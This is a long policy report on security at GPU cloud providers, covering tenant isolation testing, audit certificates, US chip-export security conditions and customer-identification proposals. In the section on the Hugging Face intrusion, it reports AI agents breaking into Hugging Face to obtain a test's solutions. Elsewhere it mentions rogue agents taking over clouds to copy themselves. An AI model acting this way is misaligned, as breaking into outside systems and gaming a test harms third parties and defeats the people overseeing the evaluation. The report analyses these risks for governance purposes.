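A developer that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, and it can patch its own software without waiting for the provider. Restricting the provider's staff to read-only access addresses a separate risk. On one tested cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every server, so anyone who stole it, or an employee who misused it, could have copied anything on those servers.

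A developer that rents bare machines still depends on the provider for the building and the network, and for cleaning the network cards between customers. It also needs engineers who can run the rest. Patel and colleagues found that most GPU renters want a cluster with ready-made control software so that they can focus on building models. These customers rely on the provider for nearly all their security, and many have no checklist for judging it.

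### How much the tests prove

The sample is not random, because providers had to agree to lend SemiAnalysis a cluster, and those that knew their security was poor had a reason to refuse. But a cluster that a provider sets up in a hurry for a reviewer may be less secure than the ones its customers use. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest because it sells research on this industry, and the article promoted both its free checking tool and its forthcoming ratings. In 2025 it stated that its income from clients did not depend on particular ratings. That addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but a company that sells newsletters still benefits from alarming findings. To their credit, the analysts also published results that disappointed them. They had expected AI tools to cause a surge in newly reported software flaws but found no clear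 change in most of the statistics they examined.

Outside sources give these findings some support. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, had found only one neocloud with strong enough isolation to consider for his customers' work, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. The research firm Omdia audited 50 neoclouds and found that 43% urgently needed to hire network engineers or security specialists, according to @IT's *ネオクラウドは「AI活用のインフラ」として使えるか？* (2026). The analysts' market survey has gaps, though. They knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders who report security flaws, but Hyperstack also advertises such rewards.

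The tests are good evidence that several providers have serious, easily avoidable faults, but weak evidence of how common such faults are. They do not show how often attackers succeed, since the analysts demonstrated access but reported no stolen models. The analysts tested only for known faults, so a provider that passed could still have others.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

While the tests were still under way, AI agents attacked a different kind of host. According to the companies' accounts, as Nanos and colleagues summarise them, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, on 9 July 2026. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 13 July and disclosed it within days. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It said they had been working on a test of hacking ability and had sought the solutions in Hugging Face's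 database.

A host may therefore have to withstand both human thieves and agents that escape from a developer's tests. A minimum standard that applied only to hosts would not have covered OpenAI's research environment, where this attack started.

### A rating in place of a law

SemiAnalysis cannot enter a data centre without permission, fine anyone or close a supplier down, but it can influence customers and investors. A good rating is evidently worth having. CoreWeave, the only provider with a platinum grade in all three editions, announced its third in a press release that quoted SemiAnalysis's founder. Some model hosts also pay attention to the ratings. SemiAnalysis's *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* includes praise from Baseten, which serves models on more than ten clouds.

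This influence depends on customers having a choice. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described a buyers' market with more than 100 providers. By September 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that GPU supply "has gone to zero". That is surely an exaggeration, but a customer who struggles to find any GPUs can't insist on better isolation. Patel and colleagues recommend putting network isolation into the contract, but a small customer can't easily get this. Omdia found that more than a third of neoclouds minimize their contractual liability.

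Low or missing grades have not kept large customers away. In the November 2025 ratings, SemiAnalysis listed IREN as "underperforming" and Nscale as "unavailable", its label for services it could not test. IREN has since opened a data centre for Microsoft, and Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). These buyers are very unlikely to have made the rating a condition of doing business, but they can do their own checks, and a low grade may have nothing to do with security.

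Investors could in principle be stricter about security, because neoclouds borrow heavily to build their sites, but share prices show little sign of this. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that rogue AI agents would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN then fell by 1.3% to 1.5% in overnight trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. Those falls are too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

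Providers have a financial reason to limit security checks before delivery. In theCUBE's interview *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos argued that neoclouds cannot make money without delivering capacity quickly. A provider that delays a cluster for a week to check its network keys loses a week's rental income.

### What a security certificate establishes

Many customers look for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's security procedures and safeguards, known as controls. That opinion can be narrow. For its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, described one of its platforms, and the auditor judged whether the controls in that description were suitably designed on 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time.

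Neither type requires all companies to use the same technical settings. An auditor can confirm that a provider has a procedure for updating software without testing each network key on each cluster. ISO 27001, the other common certificate, covers a company's system for managing security risks and has much the same limit. A provider with neither certificate can lose SemiAnalysis's recommendation, so the bronze provider that failed all four version checks probably had at least one.

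The lack of a certificate is more informative. Patel and colleagues found many small neoclouds with neither certificate, including some on a list of AMD's cloud partners. For more specific audits, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) explains how to assess tenant isolation on AI clouds.

Minimum legal standards could draw on these tests. SemiAnalysis's basic audit takes only a few minutes to run on a cluster, and updating old software or correcting a key costs little relative to the hardware. The article's list of minimum software versions was accurate only for 19 August 2026, so a law would have to require prompt patching and let someone else maintain the list. Redesign is more expensive. vCluster points out that choosing an isolation model is cheap before the first customer arrives and costly to reverse later, so a rule against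 weak designs would be hardest on small providers that already use them.

### Who falls outside the rating

The 25 providers tested are about 12% of the 209 that SemiAnalysis was tracking in November 2025. The rating published that month covered far more companies, but 26 of them, including Alibaba Cloud and Core42, were rated "unavailable", and another 22 were rated "underperforming".

Each provider's rating is also relative to its peers, according to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. A provider can therefore neglect a precaution and still earn a good grade if the whole industry neglects it. Independent hosts that serve models from single servers have little commercial reason to care about the grade.

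Security is one of ten criteria, and the others include storage, price and reliability. None of the ten covers whom a provider accepts as a customer, so a provider could earn the top grade without screening its customers.

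## Security conditions attached to US chip exports

SemiAnalysis can only warn customers away from careless suppliers, but the US government can stop many suppliers abroad from getting advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations. Its rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology.

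The government can use this power to offer data-centre operators chips on easier terms if they accept security conditions. Operators that refuse must apply for ordinary licences or go without. The government doesn't need a general law on hosts to do this, and the conditions can apply in countries where such a law would have no force. The conditions fall short of a minimum standard, because an operator that refuses them can still rent out the chips it already has. They also don't cover hosts that operate only in the United States, because selling a chip to a domestic data centre isn't an export.

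BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set out the most detailed security conditions for chip exports. The Biden administration published it a few days before leaving office. BIS reasoned that American developers needed to build large clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, but that every export, even to an approved company in an allied country, carried some risk of theft or diversion.

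### Who could apply

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk destinations, where exports were generally unrestricted, and 25 embargoed ones, including China, where the rule effectively prohibited exports. All other countries were in a middle group, for which BIS would approve exports up to a limit.

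An operator that wanted many chips in the middle group could apply to become a validated end user, a status BIS had opened to data centres in 2024. The new rule split this status in two. Universal status was for companies based in the low-risk countries and let them move chips between sites in many countries. National status covered a company's sites in one country and limited the chips it could have there. It was also open to companies based in the middle group if their government had an arrangement with the US government. Companies based in embargoed countries could not apply for either status.

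BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* limited where a company with universal status could place its AI computing power. The company could place no more than 25% outside the low-risk countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with 400,000 identical chips could therefore put 100,000 in the middle group but only 28,000 in any one country, so it would need sites in at least four countries to use its full allowance.

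### What an approved data centre had to do

The cybersecurity baseline was FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's ordinary security levels for cloud services. Operators also had to adopt nine further controls from the government's standard catalogue, NIST 800-53, including a security operations centre and penetration tests of the building. Every year, an outside assessor that had already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider had to confirm compliance.

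Some physical requirements came from the Defense Department's building criteria. Server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes. It also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and plans to stop anyone from seizing the chips.

The conditions for model weights applied to the most advanced closed models. Operators had to store these weights on devices that held no other organisation's data. They also had to work out the data rate each connection to the weights needed, monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only answers users' prompts.

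Under the six-month test, practically any commercial service would need the narrow interface. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them over six months requires only about 63 kilobytes a second. A host that sends each user 400 bytes of text a second would exceed that rate with about 160 simultaneous users. A connection slower than that rate could stay more flexible.

The operator also had to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems and run a programme to detect insider threats. Before granting anyone unescorted access, it had to check them against sanctions lists and exclude them if they had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those countries could still be hired after extra vetting.

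BIS would examine whether an embargoed country could influence the operator through the operator's shareholders, debts or managers. The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries. It also had to agree a shipment security plan with its chip supplier, report any theft or tampering within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

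Twice a year, the operator had to report how many advanced chips it had bought, moved and installed at each facility, including any it had lost or resold. It had to keep records for five years, let BIS's auditors in and report any failure to comply. If it broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its status or block further chip exports to it.

Other conditions restricted what operators could do with the chips. They needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the low-risk countries or for customers based outside them. They could serve models to users, and could fine-tune a model with up to a quarter of the operations its original training took. They also had to make sure that nobody used the chips for prohibited military purposes or human rights abuses, so in practice they had to know something about their customers.

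None of the conditions restricted the deliberate publication of weights. An independent host that ran published models still had to secure its building if it wanted validated status, but the rules on storing weights imposed no requirements on it.

### Which conditions a small provider could hardly meet

A small provider could meet many of these conditions, since counting chips, keeping logs and checking names against a sanctions list require little more than care. FedRAMP High is much harder because it requires specialist staff and an expensive audit, even if the provider owns few chips.

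Fixed security costs, such as guards, take up a larger share of revenue at a small site. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which costs about $350,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. A provider renting out 1,000 GPUs at an assumed $2.50 an hour, with no idle time, takes in about $22 million a year, so the guard post costs 1.6% of its revenue. With 100,000 GPUs at one site, the share is 0.016%. An alarm system might be cheaper, but the provider would still need someone who could arrive within 15 minutes.

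Many neoclouds also lease their space, so they cannot block up a window or search the landlord's cleaners on their own authority. They would have to write the security conditions into the lease as a passed-down duty, an obligation that a regulated company imposes on its suppliers by contract. A landlord would probably agree to this for a hyperscaler but not for a tenant with three racks of servers.

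The country limits favoured size even more directly. BIS measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule let companies buy more than 24 million TPP, or about 1,500 H100s, as a low-volume order without a licence.

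A company with universal status could put up to 7% of its computing power in one middle-group country. Unless the company owned at least about 21,000 H100s, that share came to less than the 1,500 H100s that the low-volume exemption allowed without the security conditions. The rule therefore let small providers stay in the market without making them safer. The exemption covered nearly 200 servers with eight GPUs each, and a host needs only one server to run many published models.

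### How the conditions compare with RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposes five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who take easy opportunities, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hacking groups, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

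BIS listed security measures in its annex but didn't specify which attackers they should stop. Staff vetting, the insider-threat programme and the limits on connections to the weights fit RAND's level 3 best. Some measures, such as screening owners and protecting chips in transit, are clearly aimed at foreign governments. But FedRAMP High is a general baseline for government data, and an operator could satisfy an assessor without showing that it could resist a determined intelligence service. Placing the whole package at level 3 is a rough judgement, because RAND's levels and BIS's conditions don't match measure by measure.

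A list of required measures is easier to enforce than a requirement to withstand a class of attackers, because an assessor can check each measure directly, such as whether a room has windows, but lists go out of date. The conditions would probably have caught some of the worst faults that SemiAnalysis found in 2026, such as two-year-old software, because NIST 800-53 includes controls on scanning for known flaws and repairing them. It is less certain that a general audit would have found a missing key on an InfiniBand network. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 auditing guidelines deal more directly with separating tenants on AI clouds, but they are voluntary.

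### How the conditions disappeared

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to comply with the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. No operator had to meet the main security conditions, so there is no evidence of how many would have applied, how many would have failed or what compliance would have cost.

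The text remained in the federal regulations for another 18 months, until BIS repealed most of it through an interim rule in November 2026. The same rule restricts renting computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips. Neither provision sets a security standard for data centres.

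BIS's repeal included the validated-end-user programme for data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026) also reports, in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS removed the programme's framework and the controls on model weights from the regulations. If they are right, none of the programme's security conditions remains.

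### Chips for China

Even before the repeal, BIS had written much lighter conditions for exports to China and Macau, which are riskier destinations. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, covers exports there of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS previously refused applications for these exports by default. It now considers them case by case if the exporter certifies that the sale meets certain conditions.

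Some of these conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay orders from US customers. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If US customers have received a million units of a model, for example, up to 500,000 may go to China and Macau.

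The company that receives the chips must also describe the know-your-customer checks it will use to keep military users and other banned parties from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or belong to companies based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company with thousands of small customers, such a list could be long and quickly out of date.

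A recipient that rents out the chips must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on them to any user that the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a developer that rented the chips from publishing its model for anyone to download. The AI Diffusion Rule explicitly protected publication, but the January rule doesn't mention it.

The rule requires much less for physical security. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security, and BIS decides whether the description is good enough. The rule sets no minimum standards for guards, networks or staff, and doesn't require a site inspection. BIS can ask for more in an individual licence, but a company can't tell from the rule how much security would be enough.

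Independent testing is stricter, but it covers only the chips and gives no information about the data centre where they will end up. A laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country, to check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. This prevents an exporter from passing off a better chip as an H200. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

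BIS may have had a good reason for this choice. It intended the AI Diffusion Rule to stop China from stealing American models stored abroad. But an American developer is unlikely to keep its best weights in a Chinese data centre, so theft there matters less to the US government than who uses the chips. The January rule is therefore a poor template for regulators who want hosts to protect weights.

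### The United Arab Emirates

In July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement on advanced AI chips for selected buyers in the United Arab Emirates. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, covers the country's government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries.

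The rule sets no minimum standards for cybersecurity or physical security. BIS points instead to the UAE's own export controls, its close military and commercial ties with the United States, and the American export control officer stationed there. Existing bans on certain users and uses still apply. The two governments' May 2025 agreement or contracts with individual companies may contain security terms, but the rule doesn't make approval depend on any.

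The approval for the two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The deadline gives them a much stronger reason to become American than to improve their security. SemiAnalysis could not test Core42 for its November 2025 ratings, so the public has little independent evidence of how well Core42 protects its machines.

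Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says it will consider an applicant's record and ability to comply. These criteria allow BIS to examine security, but it hasn't published a security standard that applicants could prepare for. None of the eight American companies on the list is a neocloud, although a neocloud could apply.

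| | Validated end users, 2025 | H200-class chips for China, January 2026 | United Arab Emirates, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the site | FedRAMP High, guards or alarms, vetted staff | Exporter describes physical security | No stated baseline |
| Outside check | Yearly assessment of the data centre | US laboratory tests a sample of the chips | None stated |
| Customers | Operator must prevent prohibited uses | Description of customer checks and a list of certain remote users | Existing bans on users and uses |
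| Limit on quantity | Shares of computing power by country, or a limit for each company in each country | Half of the computing power shipped to US customers | None stated for approved buyers |

### Cost, size and foreign chips

The Commerce Department objected to the AI Diffusion Rule mainly because it would have "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. It is hard to say how large that burden would have been, because official estimates cover only the time companies spend on paperwork. For the Emirates rule, BIS calculated that industry would save 25 hours and $950 a year.

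The burden would have varied greatly with size. A hyperscaler that already sells FedRAMP High services to the US government would have been familiar with many of the measures, though it would have had to extend them to sites abroad. A new operator might have spent millions of dollars on its security programme before installing its first chip. But an operator building a site for 50,000 advanced GPUs spends well over a billion dollars on hardware, so even $10 million a year for security is less than 1% of the investment. Cost is therefore a weak objection to applying these conditions to the sites where developers would keep frontier weights, though it is a strong one for small sites.

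The rule favoured large companies, but complaints about this are only partly justified, because the low-volume exemption spared small buyers and thieves have more to gain from a large site that stores closed models. Mid-sized companies had the best grounds for complaint. They were too large for the exemption and too small to benefit much from universal status, though they could have sought national status or ordinary licences. The Emirates rule also favours large American companies, without requiring better security in return, so dropping security conditions doesn't necessarily give small companies a fairer chance.

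Critics also expected the rule to drive buyers to other countries' chips. Allies and American AI companies argued that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS later complained that the rule had given partner countries "second-tier" status. Gayed claims that the rule led allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. Since BIS never enforced the rule, any such talks were a reaction to expected limits and can't show how many buyers would have switched.

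This objection is much stronger against the limits on quantity than against the security conditions. An operator can meet a security condition by spending money, but a company with national status that has reached its limit in a country cannot get more chips there under that status, however much it spends on security. A government that feels insulted by a quota may well turn to another supplier. A data centre inspection gives it less reason to switch, especially if it also wants the data centre to be secure. The Trump administration repealed both the quotas and the security conditions, although it could have dropped only the quotas.

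The US government has also tried to make switching to Chinese chips riskier. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips in breach of US export controls, and that using them anywhere in the world risked breaking US law. Cloud companies with American customers or banks have good reason to take that warning seriously, but hosts that deal only with countries under US sanctions have very little.

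Security conditions on chip exports work best on operators that expect to keep buying American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't easily take back a chip once an operator has installed it, but it can stop that operator from buying the next generation. An operator that is content to run published models on old hardware for several years has much less to lose.

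## US proposals of 2024 to make cloud providers identify customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that compute providers identify their largest AI customers so that the US government could decide which to refuse. Their proposal relies on the fact that a cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, whereas a government can't recall chips it has let a company export. They argued against banning Chinese customers from American clouds outright, because those customers would then build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere, where the US government couldn't see it.

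The Commerce Department followed in January 2024 with a proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, with duties for operators of the largest computing clusters. The three schemes differ considerably in whom they would check.

### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim would start the checks at the computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and only a handful of models had used that much. Providers can work out how much computing power a customer has used from its bills. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the threshold is about 14 million chip-hours, or $35 million at $2.50 an hour.

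Because a customer's total builds up over months, the provider would set itself warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, since most use far less and frontier developers far more. Their measure also counts experiments and failed runs, which can make a project's total usage two to four times that of the final training run. A developer could therefore reach the threshold with a model smaller than GPT-4.

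The provider would collect the company's registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also collect the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company). It would ask what the computing power was for and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose.

The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile could cover, for example, companies on sanctions lists, companies with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern, and anyone asking for far more computing power than current leading models need.

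### What the Commerce Department proposed

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks and moving on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added requirements covering foreign resellers and AI training. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

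The proposal covers infrastructure as a service, meaning any service that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice. That includes virtual machines, bare-metal servers, proxy services and free trials. The proposal sets no minimum size for providers or customers. A company renting out eight GPUs would have the same basic duties as Amazon Web Services, though it could adapt its procedures to its size.

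The definition probably leaves out most of what a model host sells, because someone who sends prompts to a ready-made model can't run other software on the host's machines. A neocloud that rents computers to a foreign host would have to identify that host, but nobody would have to identify the host's users. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies also fall outside the definition of a US provider, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's services would count as a foreign reseller.

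**Identity.** Only foreign customers need full checks, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. It would have to establish whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the remaining duties would fall away. From everyone else it would need:

- a name, address, email address and telephone number
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet
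- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access
- for a company, its country of registration and its beneficial owners.

The Department left out national identity numbers as too burdensome to verify. Providers could choose between documents and other methods, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

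A beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If five partners hold 20% each, none qualifies by ownership. Whether any of them counts as a beneficial owner would then depend on the meaning of "substantial control", which the Department asked commenters to help define.

An American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent checks, and it would certify their programmes to the Department every year. If it learned that a reseller was neglecting the checks and hadn't corrected the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This is a passed-down duty, an approach that the November 2026 rule on renting out chips takes further. The Department would struggle to fine a small company in another country, but that company's American supplier can stop serving it.

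A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the transaction could result in a large AI model useful for hacking. The report would name the customer and give payment details, the estimated number of operations, the dates and the type of chip. It would also describe the developer's protections for its model weights and any unauthorised access to the weights in the previous four years. The Commerce Department planned to publish the technical threshold separately. Biden's executive order had set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

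In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits. The company would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train such a model. Training could begin without permission and continue after a report was filed.

**Special measures.** The Commerce Secretary could ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreigner, or by customers in a whole country, after finding a pattern of hacking through American services. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary renewed it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, which is slow against hackers who change servers in days. A measure makes more sense against a reseller that has served hackers for years.

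A provider could gain an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports, by running an approved abuse-prevention programme. It would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or odd account activity, monitor for them and respond, closing accounts if necessary. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry consortium for detecting abuse. Customers of an exempt provider would avoid the identity checks but might reveal more about themselves, because the provider would monitor their conduct. Large providers with fraud teams could qualify most easily, although the consortium would lend tools to smaller ones.

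The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which was the legal basis for the reseller and training provisions. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time, so the identity checks and special measures kept their legal basis. It is unclear whether the Department has since formally withdrawn the proposal. Because a proposed rule is not binding, there is no evidence of how providers would have complied.

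### The cluster duties in SB 1047

California's bill covered far fewer companies. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines on a fast internal network with a theoretical peak of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Reaching that peak takes about 50,000 Nvidia H100s at 8-bit precision, or fewer newer chips, so almost all small providers would have been exempt.

A covered model was broadly one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. When a customer used enough computing power to train one, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat these steps before each further use on that scale. It would also have had to log internet addresses, keep its records for seven years and give them to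 the state's attorney general on request. These duties would have applied equally to American and foreign customers.

The bill also required operators to be able to promptly shut down everything that such a customer was using to train or run models, but it did not specify when they had to do so. The requirement was technically modest, but if the customer was itself a host, a full shutdown would also cut off all of that host's users.

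Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't single out the cluster duties, but SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted a year later, has no equivalent of them.

### One customer with two suppliers

Suppose the Commerce Department had kept the provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company outside the United States plans a training run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The company rents half the computing power from an American provider and half from a foreign reseller, which rents its machines from a second American provider.

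Under the Commerce proposal, the first provider and the reseller would both identify the company and record the same names, but nobody would have to compare their records. Each supplier would see a job of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold, and would report it only if it had reason to believe the customer was training something larger. Investigators who already suspected the company could find both halves later if they knew which suppliers to ask.

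Egan and Heim's threshold is much lower, so each half would be about three times that level. The first provider would fully check the company. The second would check the reseller and, if it did so properly, ask who the reseller was renting for. An honest answer would reveal the other half.

The company could split the work into ten parts of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and send each to a different provider. Every part would pass the 50% warning but stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring", in which bank customers break up deposits to avoid a reporting limit. They want providers to share information about such customers. Competitors who exchange customer data may breach antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. One technical option is private set intersection, an encryption method that lets two companies find the customers they have in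 common without revealing the rest.

SB 1047 would probably have missed even the simple split, because neither half is enough to train a covered model. If the reseller's combined orders for all its clients were enough, the cluster's operator would have learned the reseller's name and purpose, but not necessarily the company's.

| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
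| Customers checked | Anyone above the threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Anyone using enough to train a covered model |
| What the government learns without asking | High-risk customers | Large training runs by foreigners | Nothing under the cluster duties |
| Job split in two | Finds both halves if the reseller is honest | Identifies the customer twice, but may produce no report | Probably finds neither half |
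| Job split in ten | Finds it only if providers share information | Identifies the customer ten times, but may produce no report | Finds nothing |
| The same job by an American company | Same checks | No checks after proof of US status | Same checks |

Splitting a training run has a price, since training works best on one tightly connected cluster.

### Why the checks fit inference poorly

Egan and Heim's scheme leaves out inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Inference would hardly ever reach a threshold set for training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) performs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, or about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A user would have to request 500 billion such answers to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take more than 1,300 years at a million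 answers a day.

The Commerce proposal has no such threshold for identity checks, but extending them to inference would create a cost problem. The Department estimated that checking one foreign account takes 20 minutes of staff time and costs $39. That is trivial for a customer renting 10,000 GPUs, but nearly eight times the price of the sale for someone buying $5 worth of answers. Automated checks are much cheaper, though forged documents and borrowed accounts may defeat them more easily.

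In *Beyond Training*, which classifies twenty ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences between customers. Checks for training suit large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by programs with no person present. The same cloud companies serve both, so in principle they could identify customers for both, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked out how to do this in practice. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy than recording that a company has rented a cluster.

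Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as already having commercial technology in production. This rating covers whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator, and it holds only where the host cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a host backed by a capable state. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Because the ratings are based on major commercial providers, they are weak evidence about independent hosts of open-weight models.

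One threat Ansari lists is a user who spreads dangerous requests over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Identity checks could help the host link accounts that belong to one person. But if the requests come through a router, the router would have to either check identities itself or pass some information about each user's identity to the host.

Leaving inference out has become harder to defend. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which smaller or weaker models matched stronger ones by doing more computation per answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in moving regulators' attention beyond the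 developer's model. Still, the examples suggest that a customer could obtain dangerous capabilities without placing an order large enough to trigger a training check.

Egan and Heim also hoped that identity checks would stop an AI system from renting machines to copy itself, since it would have no legal identity to show. The same gap weakens this safeguard, because a copy needs only enough hardware to run, which for many models is a single server, far below their threshold. Checks on every account, as in the Commerce proposal, would have a better chance of catching such a system, provided it couldn't pass itself off as an American customer.

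### Privacy and the Constitution

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, objected that the proposal would bypass the Stored Communications Act. That law generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before obtaining customer records from a provider.

Most of the proposal would leave customers' identity records with the provider until investigators made a lawful request. The exception is the training reports, which would send names, payment details and logs of internet addresses straight to the Commerce Department. The Department could have limited this disclosure by asking first for chip counts and dates, then seeking a court order for the rest. But Biden's order required each report to include the customer's identity, so the president would have had to amend the order.

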